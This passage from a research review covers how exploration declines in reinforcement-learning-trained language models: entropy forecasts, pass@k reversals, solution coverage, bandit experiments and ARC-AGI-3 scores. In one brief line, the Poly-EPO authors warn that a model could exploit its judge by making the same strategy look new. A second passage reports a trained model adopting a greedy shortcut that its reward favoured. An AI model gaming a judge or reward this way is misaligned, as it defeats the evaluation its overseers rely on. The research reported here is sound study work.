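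Like the entropy forecasts, these tests cover a part of training when most of the change had already happened. The fitted curve for a run with the larger run's batch size rises from 93% of the possible gain at 50,000 hours to 98% at 100,000, a difference of at most about three percentage points in the score. Three repeated ScaleRL runs gave ceilings that varied by up to 1.5 points. But the choice of formula made a large difference. A power law, the usual formula for predicting the results of a language model's initial training, gave a ceiling of 1.0 when fitted to the same 50,000 hours. The S-curve gave 0.645, and the score levelled off near 0.65.

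The ceiling changed with the recipe and the model:

| Run | Fitted ceiling | GPU-hours to half the gain |
|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, batch size 768 | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Batch size 2,048 | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Longer answers allowed | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Larger model (Llama-4 Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 |

The formula can therefore favour a run that looks poor at first. According to these fitted curves, after 2,542 GPU-hours the run with smaller batches has made half of its gain, while the run with larger batches has made only 8% of its own. The larger-batch run takes the lead much later.

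Khatri and colleagues also used these two batch sizes to test entropy as a predictor. Entropy was nearly the same at each step in both runs, but the model trained with larger batches did much better on outside tests throughout. The exponential law gives only one score for each value of entropy, so a single pair of constants can't fit both runs.

Forecasts based on compute also have limits. Khatri and colleagues had to exclude the first 1,500 GPU-hours of most runs because this early period often didn't fit the curve. Some training recipes broke down before reaching their predicted ceilings. The GRPO run, for instance, became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours as more of its answers hit the length limit.

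Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that the reliability of such forecasts depends on the mix of training problems and on the subject of the test. They examined both the S-curve and a simpler rule in which each doubling of computation adds the same amount to the score. The two are hard to tell apart in the middle of a run, because the central part of an S-curve is almost straight when computation is plotted on a logarithmic scale. But only the S-curve has a ceiling, so a good fit to part of a run is weak evidence of where, or whether, the model will stop improving.

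### A law that depends on the recipe

The exponential law is best understood as describing runs in which nobody interferes with entropy. In those runs, the same updates that make correct answers more likely also reduce entropy, so entropy and score can each be predicted from the other. If an engineer intervenes to keep entropy up, the old constants give the wrong score for the new entropy, and the old ceiling no longer applies.

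Some changes to the training recipe, such as switching between GRPO, RLOO and PRIME, leave the law intact. But the ceiling depends on the recipe as well as on the model and its training problems. When Khatri and colleagues computed the network's last layer at higher numerical precision, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 with the same model and problems. An entropy curve can therefore show roughly where a run will stall if its recipe stays the same and earlier runs with that recipe followed the law, but not how far the model could improve under a different recipe.

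## Exploration measured as the number of different solutions a model can find

Entropy measures how random a model's choices are, but not whether that randomness helps it find solutions. A more direct test is to let the model attempt each problem many times, then count either the problems it solves at least once (pass@k) or the different correct solutions it finds to each problem (solution coverage). Both often fall during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. How much they fall depends on the model, the training recipe and the test. A model may still be able to carry out a solution that it no longer produces.

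### Calculating pass@k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over a set of problems. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Researchers don't know p, so they make a larger number of attempts, n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

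where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. Suppose 2 of 10 attempts are correct and k is 3. There are 120 ways to choose three attempts, and 56 of them include only wrong ones, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is neither too high nor too low on average. Putting the observed success rate of 20% into the simpler formula would give 49%, and that shortcut is too low on average.

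Training can improve a model's results with one attempt and worsen them with many. In this invented example, the test has one easy and one hard problem:

| | Easy problem | Hard problem | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 before training | 50% | 1% | 25.5% |
| Pass@1 after training | 90% | 0.01% | 45.0% |
| Pass@256 before training | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Pass@256 after training | 100% | 3% | 51% |

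The trained model is ahead with up to four attempts per problem and behind with five or more. Extra attempts soon stop helping on the easy problem, so the result depends more and more on the hard one.

### Base models that overtake their trained versions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this reversal in maths, programming and image-based problems. They compared trained models with the base models they started from. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. On the Minerva test, the base version of a 32-billion-parameter model led by about nine percentage points at k = 128.

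They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with GRPO and tested it at several checkpoints:

| Training steps | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 42.5% | 64.3% |

On new problems, 82% of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, but only 15% of the loss in pass@256 did. Entropy usually falls fastest at the start of a run, so its half-life would have been a poor guide to when this model lost coverage. The choice of algorithm also affected pass@256 about as much as the first 150 steps did. Of six algorithms compared on the same problems, three scored slightly above the base model at pass@256 and three slightly below.

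Yue and colleagues concluded that training made the models better at finding solutions they could already find, without adding new ones. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all among those 23. By contrast, a model trained on worked solutions from a stronger model solved more problems than its base model at every k.

Lower entropy explained only part of the drop in pass@k. Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's improved its pass@k slightly, but the score remained below the base model's.

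### Longer training and lucky guesses

One reply was that the training had been too short. Liu and colleagues trained a model called ProRL for much longer than usual. According to *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), they argue that prolonged training widens the range of problems a model can solve and keeps it ahead of its base model. The gains were clearest on puzzles where the base model had struggled. They suggested that base models may already have had so much training in maths that little was left to discover.

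Another objection is that a base model could have gained from lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues made 1,024 attempts at each AIME problem in their main comparison, and every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would be right 0.1% of the time, but it would have a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts (its pass@1024).

They checked for guessing by reading solutions to problems that a model had solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, a test of school maths, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On the AIME, the figures were five of six and four of six. Guessing therefore doesn't seem to explain the reversal, although the AIME sample is tiny.

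Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proposed a stricter measure called CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. By this measure, they found that training did extend the range of maths problems models could solve.

The prompt can affect the stricter measure too. Some models can reason at length before answering, but a prompt template can suppress this thinking mode. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) reports large gains on the stricter measure after 100 training steps when the template suppressed thinking. When the model used its thinking mode before and after training, with a limit of 16,000 tokens, pass@256 on harder problems changed by no more than 0.4 points. On 50 especially hard problems, the stricter measure rose by an estimated 2 to 10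 points, but these gains could be due to chance. Much of the apparent gain therefore came from training the model to reason at length despite the template.

### Where the dispute stands in late 2026

Both sides had treated it as established that the two pass@k curves cross. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Yang (2026) tested whether chance could have produced the crossing. Estimates at different values of k reuse the same attempts, so separate error bars at each k can't establish a crossing. Yang required clear evidence that the trained model was ahead at some small k and behind at some larger one.

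Of nine public models tested under the usual token limits, only one met Yang's criterion for confirming a reversal. It passed narrowly, and failed after an adjustment for the number of tests. The nine included four models that Yue and colleagues used as main examples. With 1,000 problems and 256 attempts at each, the criterion had only a 14% chance of confirming a reversal of the size estimated for ProRL, so the other reversals may still be real.

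Token limits can also hide a reversal, because an answer cut off at the limit counts as wrong. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, a base model with 1.5 billion parameters hit the limit in 31% of attempts, compared with 12% for a trained version called DeepScaleR. On the same 1,000 problems, the curves didn't cross at 8,000 tokens. They crossed at 16,000, but that could be due to chance. At 32,000, the reversal was statistically clear.

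Yang then tested four trained models on 1,060 new competition problems with the limit at 32,000 tokens:

| Trained model | Parameters | Lead over base model at k = 1 | Lead at k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 1.5 billion | +7.6 points | −2.0 points |
| ProRL | 1.5 billion | +11.4 points | −2.1 points |
| AceReason-Nemotron | 7 billion | +5.3 points | +0.8 points |
| Skywork-OR1 | 7 billion | +3.7 points | −0.1 points |

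Both smaller models show a statistically clear loss, but neither larger model does. Prolonged training evidently didn't keep ProRL ahead in competition maths, though this test didn't include the puzzles on which it had gained most. In Yang's own GRPO runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the base model overtook the trained one at about 200 attempts and stayed ahead up to 4,096.

A small net loss can also hide larger gains and losses. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, found that after training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could solve some problems it had previously failed in all 256 attempts, but could no longer solve a larger number that it had solved before. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, likewise found that models lost more correct solutions than they gained. Some apparent gains may be luck, since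 a model that solves a problem 0.2% of the time has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

An experiment by Yuan and colleagues gives stronger evidence of real gains. When they updated the model only on problems where all eight training attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. They reason that even one success in eight suggests a success rate of about 12.5%, so 256 attempts are practically certain to include a correct one. More training on that problem can't improve its pass@256 but can still narrow the model's answers.

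*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems the base model solves so rarely that small training groups usually contain no correct attempts.

The evidence now suggests that ordinary training mainly makes models more reliable and often lowers pass@k by a few points when k is large. But some models show no such loss, and some training methods raise pass@k even at large k. These findings are narrower than the claims that began the dispute. They all come from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they don't show what happens in the largest systems.

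### Counting every solution to a puzzle

Pass@k counts a problem as solved whether the model can find one solution or twenty. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, measured the variety of solutions directly with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. For example, 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 and 4 × 9 − 7 − 5 both make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9. A program can list every solution, so the researchers know which ones a model has missed.

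They studied two models with 3 billion parameters. They trained Qwen2.5-3B themselves with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO, and took public checkpoints of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct trained with GRPO. Each checkpoint made 320 attempts at each of 150 new puzzles in the PPO run, or 135 in the GRPO run. These are the results for PPO:

| Checkpoint | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Solution coverage |
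|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| Step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| Step 75 | 12.9% | 54.3% | 28.3% |
| Step 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| Step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

Coverage first more than tripled, because the base model gave fewer than 3% of its answers in a valid format. It then fell by 67% between step 50 and step 275, though the final model still covered slightly more solutions than the base model did. In the GRPO run, coverage fell by 43%, from 46.7% at step 25 to 26.8% at step 450, while pass@1 rose from 12.1% to 42.9%.

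The decline was not exponential. The PPO figures imply a half-life of 87 steps between steps 50 and 150 and 276 steps between steps 150 and 275, and coverage barely changed over the last 50 steps. A forecast based on the early half-life would have predicted 5.6% coverage at the end, half the true figure.

Coverage fell from 56% to 29% even on the 58 puzzles that the model solved at both step 50 and step 275, so the decline was not due only to puzzles it had stopped solving.

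### Solutions a model has lost and solutions it no longer starts

A model can stop producing a solution either because it no longer starts that solution or because it can no longer complete it. To distinguish these causes, Zhou and Li grouped solutions by their opening, meaning the first number and operation. Both solutions above open with "4 ×".

They first measured how training changed the probability the model gave to correct solutions written by a program. In the PPO run, the log-probability of the text before the first operation fell by 4.50 nats per token, compared with 0.28 for the rest of the solution. In the GRPO run, the drops were 8.08 and 0.71. Under PPO, the drop per token was about 16 times larger before the first operation, but that text is short, so it accounts for about 74% of the total drop.

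They then gave the trained model an opening, such as "Let me try: 4 ×", and had it complete the solution. The final PPO model produced a valid solution with the chosen opening in 1.8% of attempts without this help and in 21.2% with it. For the GRPO model, the rate rose from 10.4% to 18.8%.

Part of that increase is automatic, because a model given an opening always uses it. Comparing it with the earlier checkpoint is more informative. Given the same kind of opening, the PPO model succeeded in 11.3% of attempts at step 50 and 21.2% at step 275, so it had become better at finishing these solutions even though it was now less likely to start them.

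This held even for 28 groups of solutions that the model had used at step 50 but never produced in 320 attempts at step 275. Given the opening of a solution from these groups, the step-275 model completed 53% of its attempts and the step-50 model completed 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. When Zhou and Li tried 276 other groups that the step-275 model never entered, it completed only 8.7%. A solution that the model once used often is therefore much easier to revive than one that was always unlikely.

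Repeated sampling can't establish that a solution is lost. At step 275, the model failed all 2,048 attempts at each of 33 puzzles it had solved at step 50. But when Zhou and Li inserted a workable opening after one of its failed attempts, it completed a solution with that opening 17.6% of the time.

Longer problems give mixed results. Zhou and Li gave a trained model first calculations that its base model had used on two maths tests but that the trained model had never used in 64 attempts. The trained model then finished correctly 85% of the time on GSM8K and 71% on MATH500. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) also supports the idea that abilities survive training, since it found that training changed a model's outputs without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

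Yang's results on competition problems look more like real losses. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts, while ProRL solved one 105 times and the other never. Across the models, training reduced the solve rate to zero on about 2–3% of the problems that the base model could solve, usually because the trained model kept returning the same wrong answer. Most of these problems remained unsolved even when Yang gave the trained model up to 4,096 tokens of the base model's correct reasoning.

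The results are compatible because the tasks differ in length. A Countdown solution needs only 6 to 10 more tokens after its opening, whereas a competition problem can need thousands, which gives the model many chances to return to a familiar mistake. Falling coverage should therefore not count as lost ability until researchers have tested whether the model can finish the missing solutions when given a good start.

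### Restoring coverage from an earlier checkpoint

If a model can still carry out its unused solutions, a small change may bring them back. Zhou and Li tried several changes to the final PPO model, using 100 puzzles and 64 attempts at each:

| Change | Pass@1 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8% | 11.1% |
| Ask for a different method | 28.2% | 12.5% |
| Raise the temperature from 0.7 to 1 | 26.4% | 12.7% |
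| Average the weights of later layers with those from step 50 | 30.5% | 15.2% |
| Take half the attempts from the step-50 checkpoint | 16.1% | 21.1% |

Averaging the weights in layers 20 to 28 raised coverage by 37% without a measurable loss of accuracy. Splitting the attempts between checkpoints recovered more solutions but lost much of the improvement from training. Both methods require a saved early checkpoint.

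Stronger randomness raised coverage more but also lowered pass@1 more. With 320 attempts per puzzle, the best of 20 sampling settings reached 19.4% coverage, still well below the 33.7% at step 50, and reduced pass@1 to 23.8%.

### Training that rewards variety

Some training methods avoid much of the loss. Zhou and Li fine-tuned the model that the GRPO run started from, using written Countdown solutions with up to four different ones per puzzle. The fine-tuned model was less accurate than the GRPO model, with a pass@1 of 33.3% against 42.9%, but far more varied, with a coverage of 70.9% against 26.8%. They also examined OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters that went through two other stages of training before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised its pass@1 on six maths tests from 50.8% to 61.3% and its pass@64 from 78.4% to 82.8%, and only slightly reduced the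 variety of its first calculations.

Yuan and colleagues' training method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, gives most weight to problems that the model has not yet solved and skips those it usually solves. On MATH500, GRPO raised pass@1 from 64.5% to 77.5% but lowered pass@256 from 96.2% to 93.0%. The new method reached 75.6% on pass@1 and 96.6% on pass@256. On the 2025 AIME, it raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, a difference of only three problems.

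Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, reward variety itself. Their algorithm scores sets of answers, multiplying two numbers:

score = average reward × (number of different strategies / number of answers)

A second language model groups the answers by strategy. Each answer's advantage is the average score of the sets that contain it, minus the average score of all the sets.

Suppose a model attempts a problem four times. Three attempts use algebra and succeed, and the fourth uses geometry and fails. Poly-EPO scores every possible set of three attempts. The all-algebra set scores 1 × 1/3, or 0.33, and each of the three mixed sets scores 2/3 × 2/3, or 0.44. The failed geometry attempt gets an advantage of +0.03, and each algebra attempt gets −0.01. GRPO would give the geometry attempt −1.73 and each algebra attempt +0.58. Poly-EPO can therefore preserve an unfamiliar strategy until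 the model learns to use it successfully.

Orney and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on about 53,000 maths problems and report pass@k gains of up to 20% on maths tests. With as few as 32 attempts, the base model outperformed the model trained with GRPO. During training, the number of different strategies among correct answers began to fall after about 200 steps under GRPO but kept rising under Poly-EPO. Adding a bonus for rare strategies to GRPO's reward kept the number roughly constant. In separate tests on multiplication and equations with infinitely many valid solutions, Poly-EPO found more than five times as many successful strategies as GRPO.

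The extra variety was also useful when the researchers took the most common of several answers as the final one. Poly-EPO's answers agreed with each other less often than GRPO's, but the most common answer was right at least as often.

The method relies on the second model to judge which strategies are different. Orney and colleagues warn that a model could learn to exploit this judge, for instance by making the same strategy look new. Long answers are also difficult to handle, because the judge has to read all the attempts at a problem together.

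## Exploration measured in a finished model choosing actions

Entropy and solution coverage show how training changes a model. Researchers can also test how a finished model, with fixed weights, explores within a single game, such as the gambler's choice among slot machines.

### How the tests work

The prompt describes the game, for instance five buttons that each give a reward with an unknown probability, and states the number of rounds. The model names a button, and the software draws the reward, adds it to the record in the prompt and prompts the model for its next choice. The record either lists every round or gives each button's number of plays and average reward. Researchers repeat the game many times and compare the model with standard algorithms, usually Thompson sampling, an upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule and a greedy rule, which tries each button once and then always plays the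 one with the highest average so far.

Much of this research follows the design in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024). In the paper's main game, one of five buttons gave a reward 60% of the time, and each of the other four did so 40% of the time. Most of the games lasted 100 rounds.

### Four measures

Regret in this game grows by an average of 0.2 wins each time the model plays an inferior button. A model stuck on an inferior button loses 20 wins over 100 rounds, and one that always chooses at random loses 16. Regret rises in a straight line for both, while a good learner's regret levels off. But average regret can hide failures. If half the runs locked onto the best button immediately and half onto an inferior one, average regret would be 10, about what Thompson sampling loses in a typical game. Luck also shifts the number of wins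 in a single game by about five either way, more than the difference between UCB and the greedy rule.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore added measures of the choices themselves. Suffix-failure frequency is the share of runs in which the player never chooses the best option again after a given round, often the halfway point. A longer game may not correct this failure. Under the greedy rule, one unlucky play can cause it. If the best option gives no reward on its first play and at least one other option does, the player never returns to the best option, because its average stays at zero while the other's stays above zero. This sequence alone occurs in 35% of games. Researchers can use this measure only when they know which option is best.

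The share of greedy choices is the proportion of rounds in which the player picks an option with the highest average so far. A high share suggests little exploration, but it can also mean that the player has already found the best option.

Researchers can identify players that never settle on an option by measuring how often they pick their least-chosen one. They multiply that option's share of the rounds by the number of options, so a player that spreads its choices evenly scores 1. If the least-chosen of five buttons gets 4 plays in 100 rounds, the score is 0.20. The score should fall gradually as the player learns which buttons are poor. An early drop to nearly zero means that the player hardly tried at least one button. Because the score covers all rounds so far, it responds slowly when exploration stops. If the player in the example never presses its least-chosen button after round 100,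 the score is still 0.10 at round 200.

### GPT-4 in a five-button game

Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 with up to 32 prompt designs. The basic prompt listed every round and asked only for the next button. Other versions hinted that the model should explore, summarised the record, asked for step-by-step reasoning, or asked for a probability for each button, from which the software then drew the choice. These are some of the results for 100-round games, with ten runs for each GPT-4 prompt and 1,000 for each algorithm:

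| Player | Median wins | Suffix failures from round 50 | Greedy choices | Least-chosen option (scaled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 49 | 1% | 62% | 0.28 |
| UCB | 51 | 2% | 76% | 0.18 |
| Greedy rule | 48 | 48% | 100% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 53 | 50% | 52% | 0.03 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt, temperature 1 | 54 | 40% | 46% | 0.04 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt, asked for probabilities | 47 | 0% | 45% | 0.41 |
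| GPT-4, hint, summary and reinforced reasoning | 49 | 0% | 69% | 0.33 |

In its median run with the basic prompt, GPT-4 won more often than any of the algorithms, but it abandoned the best button in half of its runs. In a longer test of 500 rounds, it abandoned the best button in over 60% of 20 runs, and its total reward fell clearly behind. Its greedy share did not reveal this problem. The share was lower than Thompson sampling's, because a model can often pick buttons that don't look best and still never return to the best one.

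When GPT-4 gave probabilities instead of a single choice, it explored too much rather than too little. It never stopped trying the best button, but it kept playing all five at similar rates and didn't use what it had learned.

The only combination that avoided both failures was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a summary of the record and a reminder at the end of the prompt to reason step by step. In 40 games of 200 rounds, it had one suffix failure. When the prompt listed every round instead of summarising them, it had five. Chance could explain this difference, but five failures in 40 is well above UCB's rate of 2%.

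The least-chosen scores also give a rough rate of decline for the successful prompt. They correspond to 6.6 plays of the least-chosen button in 100-round games and 11.6 in 200-round games, which implies that GPT-4's exploration fell by about a quarter, from 6.6 plays in the first hundred rounds to 5.0 in the second. The same calculation gives a drop of about a third for Thompson sampling and two thirds for UCB. The GPT-4 estimate is uncertain because it compares separate games and only ten of them had 100 rounds.

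Small changes in a prompt's wording can also affect exploration. Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration with Foundation Models*, told models to maximise reward either "by pulling" the best arm or "by finding out" which arm was best. With the first wording, models often committed early to an inferior arm. With the second, GPT-4 was competitive with the standard algorithms when the two arms' success rates differed by at least 40 percentage points, but struggled when they differed by 20 points.

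Raising the temperature is a less reliable remedy. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports that in two-option games, more random sampling mainly changed the models' surface behaviour and left their rigid strategy in place. Higher temperatures could also produce answers in the wrong format, which add randomness but no useful information.

A single decision is hard to judge apart from the game it came from, because the same rule can explore often or rarely depending on what has already happened. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave the UCB algorithm records of random play, it chose the least-tried button 46% of the time. When they gave it records of its own play, it did so only 9% of the time.

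### Better average results with more permanent mistakes

Training a model on these games can improve its average results while making it more likely to abandon the best option. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on games with five options. Each option had a randomly drawn average payout, and individual payouts varied around it.

One model learned from written examples of UCB calculations. Three others learned by reinforcement learning, with rewards for high payouts, for low regret or for making the same choice as UCB. Training games lasted 50 rounds and test games 300. The table shows the results for the models with 7 billion parameters, each of which played 64 test games:

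| Player | Average payout | Best option chosen | Greedy choices | Suffix failures from round 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.79 | 63.1% | 65.4% | 0 of 64 |
| Rewarded for payouts | 1.01 | 79.8% | 91.7% | 3 of 64 |
| Rewarded for low regret | 1.01 | 81.1% | 95.8% | 4 of 64 |
| Trained on UCB calculations | 1.05 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 4 of 64 |
| Rewarded for matching UCB | 1.05 | 85.7% | 97.0% | 6 of 64 |
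| UCB | 1.04 | 80.6% | 95.4% | 3 of 64 |
| Greedy rule | 1.01 | 71.7% | 98.3% | 16 of 64 |

The "untrained" model, which had no training on these games, never permanently stopped choosing the best option, but it spent over a third of its rounds on other options. The model rewarded for matching UCB had suffix failures in six of the 64 games. Even if it never chose the best option in those six, it must have done so in about 95% of rounds in the other 58. Its gains in most games outweighed its losses in a few, so average regret fell although suffix failures rose.

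Each failure would lose more reward in a longer game. A player that never gives up on the best option and keeps improving will eventually overtake one that abandons it in 9% of games. But the untrained model was far from overtaking the model trained to match UCB, choosing the best option in only 67% of the last 250 rounds, compared with 89%. The suffix failure rate also doesn't measure how much reward was lost, and some of the abandoned options may have been only slightly better than the ones the models kept.

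Each player played only 64 games, so the evidence of a rise is clearest for the model that failed six times. Chance would not easily explain the difference between six failures and none, but it could explain the difference between six and UCB's three.

Chen and colleagues found a likely cause in that model's written reasoning. In the UCB rule they used, the exploration bonus is

0.5 × √(ln t / n)

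where t is the round and n is the number of times the player has tried the option. The trained model usually wrote a different formula:

0.5 × √(ln(n + 1) / n)

The second bonus stays the same while the player leaves an option alone. Suppose an option has averaged 0.5 over five plays, and the favourite averages 1.0. UCB's bonus for the neglected option grows from 0.44 at round 50 to 0.53 at round 300, and UCB tries the option again around round 500. The model's bonus stays at 0.30, so the option's score stays at 0.80, and the model tries it again only if the favourite's average drops.

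The reward encouraged this shortcut because UCB chooses greedily in most late rounds, so a model that simply picks the highest average usually matches it. The model also made arithmetic mistakes and didn't follow its own formula exactly. Over 86% of its departures from the formula were greedy choices.

### Having a model carry out Thompson sampling

Instead of leaving the strategy to the model, a programmer can have it carry out the steps of an algorithm that explores well. Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, did this with a version of Thompson sampling. They divided the work among three language models:

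1. The first writes down one plausible hypothesis about the world, based on a text that describes what is known and how uncertain it is.
2. The second acts as if that hypothesis were true.
3. The third updates the text with the results, and the process repeats.

None of the three is told to explore. Exploration comes from the changing hypotheses, provided they vary enough. In the five-button game with GPT-4o, the first model at a temperature of 1 often produced hypotheses that favoured the button with the most successes so far, so the system behaved almost greedily. At 1.2, the system had lower regret over 100 rounds than ordinary Thompson sampling, though this was measured in only 20 runs. Temperature was more useful here because it varied the hypothesis that guided the choice.

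The method also works in tasks without a fixed list of numerical options. Arumugam and Griffiths tested it on three-digit combination locks and on Wordle, a game of guessing a hidden five-letter word. In both, it found the answer more efficiently than other designs for language-model agents.

Another test used a simulated river with three positions. Swimming downstream earned a reliable 0.005, while reaching the upstream end earned 1 but required repeated attempts against the current. An agent that reused its full history in the prompt settled for the small reward in 60% of runs. The Thompson-sampling method also failed with GPT-4o, which did not reliably track the probabilities. The method matched the ordinary algorithm when it used o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length, but planning problems returned in a longer river.

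### Suggesting options and choosing between them

A model that fails a bandit game may be bad at exploring, or it may be unable to tell from past results which option is doing best. Harris and Slivkins (2025) tested the two abilities separately in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*

In the exploitation test, models saw a complete record of five buttons and had to name the one with the highest average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often got this wrong, especially when the record was long or the averages were close, which partly explains GPT-4's earlier failures. GPT-5-mini was right every time. A newer model might therefore do better at the full game without any change in its tendency to explore.

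In a harder task, where the best choice depended on changing circumstances such as the objects in a room, even GPT-5.2 did worse than linear regression, a simple statistical method that fits straight-line relationships. Linear regression itself chose correctly only about 70% of the time, because the true relationships weren't straight lines.

The models were better at suggesting what to try. For each of 943 people, Harris and Slivkins had a model pick 10 films from a catalogue of 1,682, and UCB then chose among those 10 for 1,000 rounds. UCB scored 735 with Mistral-7B's picks, 672 with Qwen2.5's and 570 with random films. Models also did well at suggesting titles for research papers and answers to open-ended questions.

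Narrowing the options is a different part of exploration from deciding when to stop. A model that knows which films people tend to like can skip most of the catalogue, so it needs fewer trials. But each list was made before the first round, and an ordinary algorithm made every later choice. The experiment therefore does not measure how quickly a model's own exploration declines.

### Delegation and biochemistry tasks in 2026

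Early lock-in also appears outside button games. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), a model chose which of two other AI agents would do a task in each of 50 rounds. Over 30 runs, the number of times it chose the better agent clustered near 0 and near 50. It usually committed within the first few rounds, sometimes to the worse agent. UCB mostly chose the better agent but occasionally tried the other.

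Exploration is better measured from a model's choices than from its stated intentions. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) reports that models trained to reason at length mentioned exploration in 92% of their written reasoning. A second model rated how strongly each passage expressed an intention to explore. These ratings had no measurable correlation with how rare the chosen action was or how much it differed from earlier ones, and only a weak correlation with how much the action widened the range of possibilities tried. All three correlations became positive when the models could use a tool that estimated uncertainty, so part of the problem may be that the models estimate their own uncertainty poorly.

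### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a set of unfamiliar games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell, but is not told the rules or the goal and can learn them only by acting. Each game has at least six levels. The designers checked that sequences of up to a million random actions would not complete any level after the first, so a high score requires more than lucky guessing.

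The score compares the number of actions the player uses on each level with the median among people who completed it. A score of 100% means completing every level at least as efficiently as that human baseline. The best scores on the standard setup rose quickly during 2026. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, give the first two figures below, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* give the next two:

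| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Best at launch | 0.51% |
| Early July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| Late July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |

Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher still in November, at 79%, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

The software around a model has a large effect on these scores. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. When GPT-6 Astra ran in a setup that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves, its best score was 99.9%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that a similar change raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Zeng and colleagues reached about 99% on those games by having existing models write each game's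 rules as a program and test the program's predictions, though they also reran low-scoring games with a second model and kept the better result. The weights stayed the same in all these cases, so a low score on the standard setup may reflect poor record-keeping more than an inability to explore.

The results show that leading models can explore effectively when a task requires it. With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It could also resume learning after an early success. In one maze game, where it could write and run code, it first built a program for navigation, then added rules for combat, and later modelled moving patrols. A player that permanently stopped exploring after its first success would have had trouble with the combat and patrols.

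But the scores don't measure how fast exploration declines, because they count every action on a level, whether the player was testing a rule or carrying out a plan. A model that explored for 30 actions and then executed a 20-action solution would get the same score as one that mixed the two over 50 actions. The scoring also favours players that stop exploring as soon as they understand a level. The scores that rose from March to November came from different models, so they don't show how any one system changed.

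The games also require little persistence. ARC Prize points out that the rules are deterministic and the goals closed-ended. One press can reveal what a key does in a given situation, whereas a gambler needs many plays to distinguish a 60% payout rate from a 40% one. A model could therefore do very well on ARC-AGI-3 and still give up too early on an option with noisy rewards. To measure how exploration declines within these games, researchers would have to identify the actions whose results the model could not yet predict and track their share from the start of each level to the end.

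## Telling real decline from measurement artefacts

A measure of exploration can fall even when a model explores as much as before. Entropy drops when a model makes fewer mistakes or words its answers more uniformly, and some training algorithms lower it even when the rewards are random. Researchers can control for each of these effects, but if they don't, the half-life they measure may reflect something other than a decline in exploration.

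### Fewer mistakes

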